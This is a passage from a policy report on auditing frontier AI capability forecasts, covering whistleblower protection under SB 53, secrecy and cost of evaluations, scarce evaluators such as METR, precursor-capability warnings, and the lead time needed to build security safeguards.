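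SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. An employee who knew that a filed forecast was false could probably use this protection. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the Act gives less protection to an employee who shares the same concern with one of them. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

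### Secrecy, cost and scarce auditors

Checking a forecast requires the company's trial results, which are among its most valuable secrets because they would show competitors how efficiently it trains models. The final forecast and test score reveal much less. A sensible compromise is to let an evaluator refit the forecast on the company's premises and publish only whether the refit agreed with the original, how far the final result was from the forecast, and whether the company withheld anything important.

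Companies sometimes exaggerate how much they need to hide. When Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models, he acknowledged that they would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve less than two weeks later. Before they did this, an auditor would probably have had to keep such figures secret.

Most of the testing would be cheap compared with a large training run. One attempt at a simulated network attack costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000, as noted earlier. Making ten attempts with each of two sets of tools, at each of five points in a training run, would therefore cost around $400,000. Trials with people take longer. The Frontier Model Forum describes an assessment in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. A regulator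 could reserve these trials for models that have done unexpectedly well on cheaper tests.

Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a handful of small organisations do much of the remaining outside testing. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Relying on so few groups also threatens their independence, because an evaluator that upsets one company could lose a large part of its work.

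In a forecast audit, an ordinary auditor can check job logs and electricity bills, and a statistician can refit a curve. Only elicitation and the search for manipulated training need rare specialists who could have built the model themselves. A regulator could reserve those specialists for runs with forecasts near a threshold, plus a random sample of other runs to deter cheating.

### Would early-warning tests be enough?

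A reasonable objection is that the regulator could skip the forecast and test the model repeatedly during training. The tests would measure the model itself, while the forecast depends on much smaller models. A company could start with easy tests and add harder ones as the model improved.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a finer set of warnings, based on the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to find software flaws before it can break into a network by exploiting a new one. Apollo wants developers to tell government institutes about such skills as soon as they notice them. These reports could give a warning while scores on the full task are still zero, although the last skill might appear only shortly before the dangerous ability.

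Testing at intervals also relies on a forecast, because someone has to decide how far apart the tests can safely be. METR's template requires a full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. This schedule is safe only if a model can't go from harmless to dangerous within one interval. In the invented scaling-law example, four times the compute raised a score from 21 to 38 percent. The warning level would therefore have to be at least 17 points below the threshold.

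Under METR's template, a company must make a case before it makes its leading models larger. It must use test results and scaling laws to argue that the next step won't cross a threshold without the right safeguards, and an outside organisation must approve the argument. METR wrote the template for developers behind the frontier and cautions that it may not be adequate for the most advanced companies, but the combination of forecasting and testing would suit them too.

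The main argument for forecasting before the run is that some safeguards take a long time to build. Belfield notes that reaching the highest security level defined by RAND, a research institute, could require tighter control of hardware and software and more vetting of staff. A company can't do that in the 23 days of pretraining that remain after the 60 percent checkpoint. Under METR's template, a company must halt if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is adequate. If the security takes six months to build, the halt will last about five months, and the company will be under great pressure to declare the model safe instead.

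This argument is weaker for safeguards that every large developer should have anyway, such as good security. A forecast is most useful for slower or more expensive preparations, where six months' warning is valuable even if the forecasts are often wrong.

In the specimen run, the original forecast gave only a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold, so the early warning came from the 60 percent checkpoint. The score there was 27 percent, below the threshold of 50, but the company paused because the score was outside the range it had filed in March. Under a rule that compared scores only with the threshold, the company would have continued, and it could have learned about the problem only after post-training, when a model that scored 54 percent was already stored on poorly protected servers.
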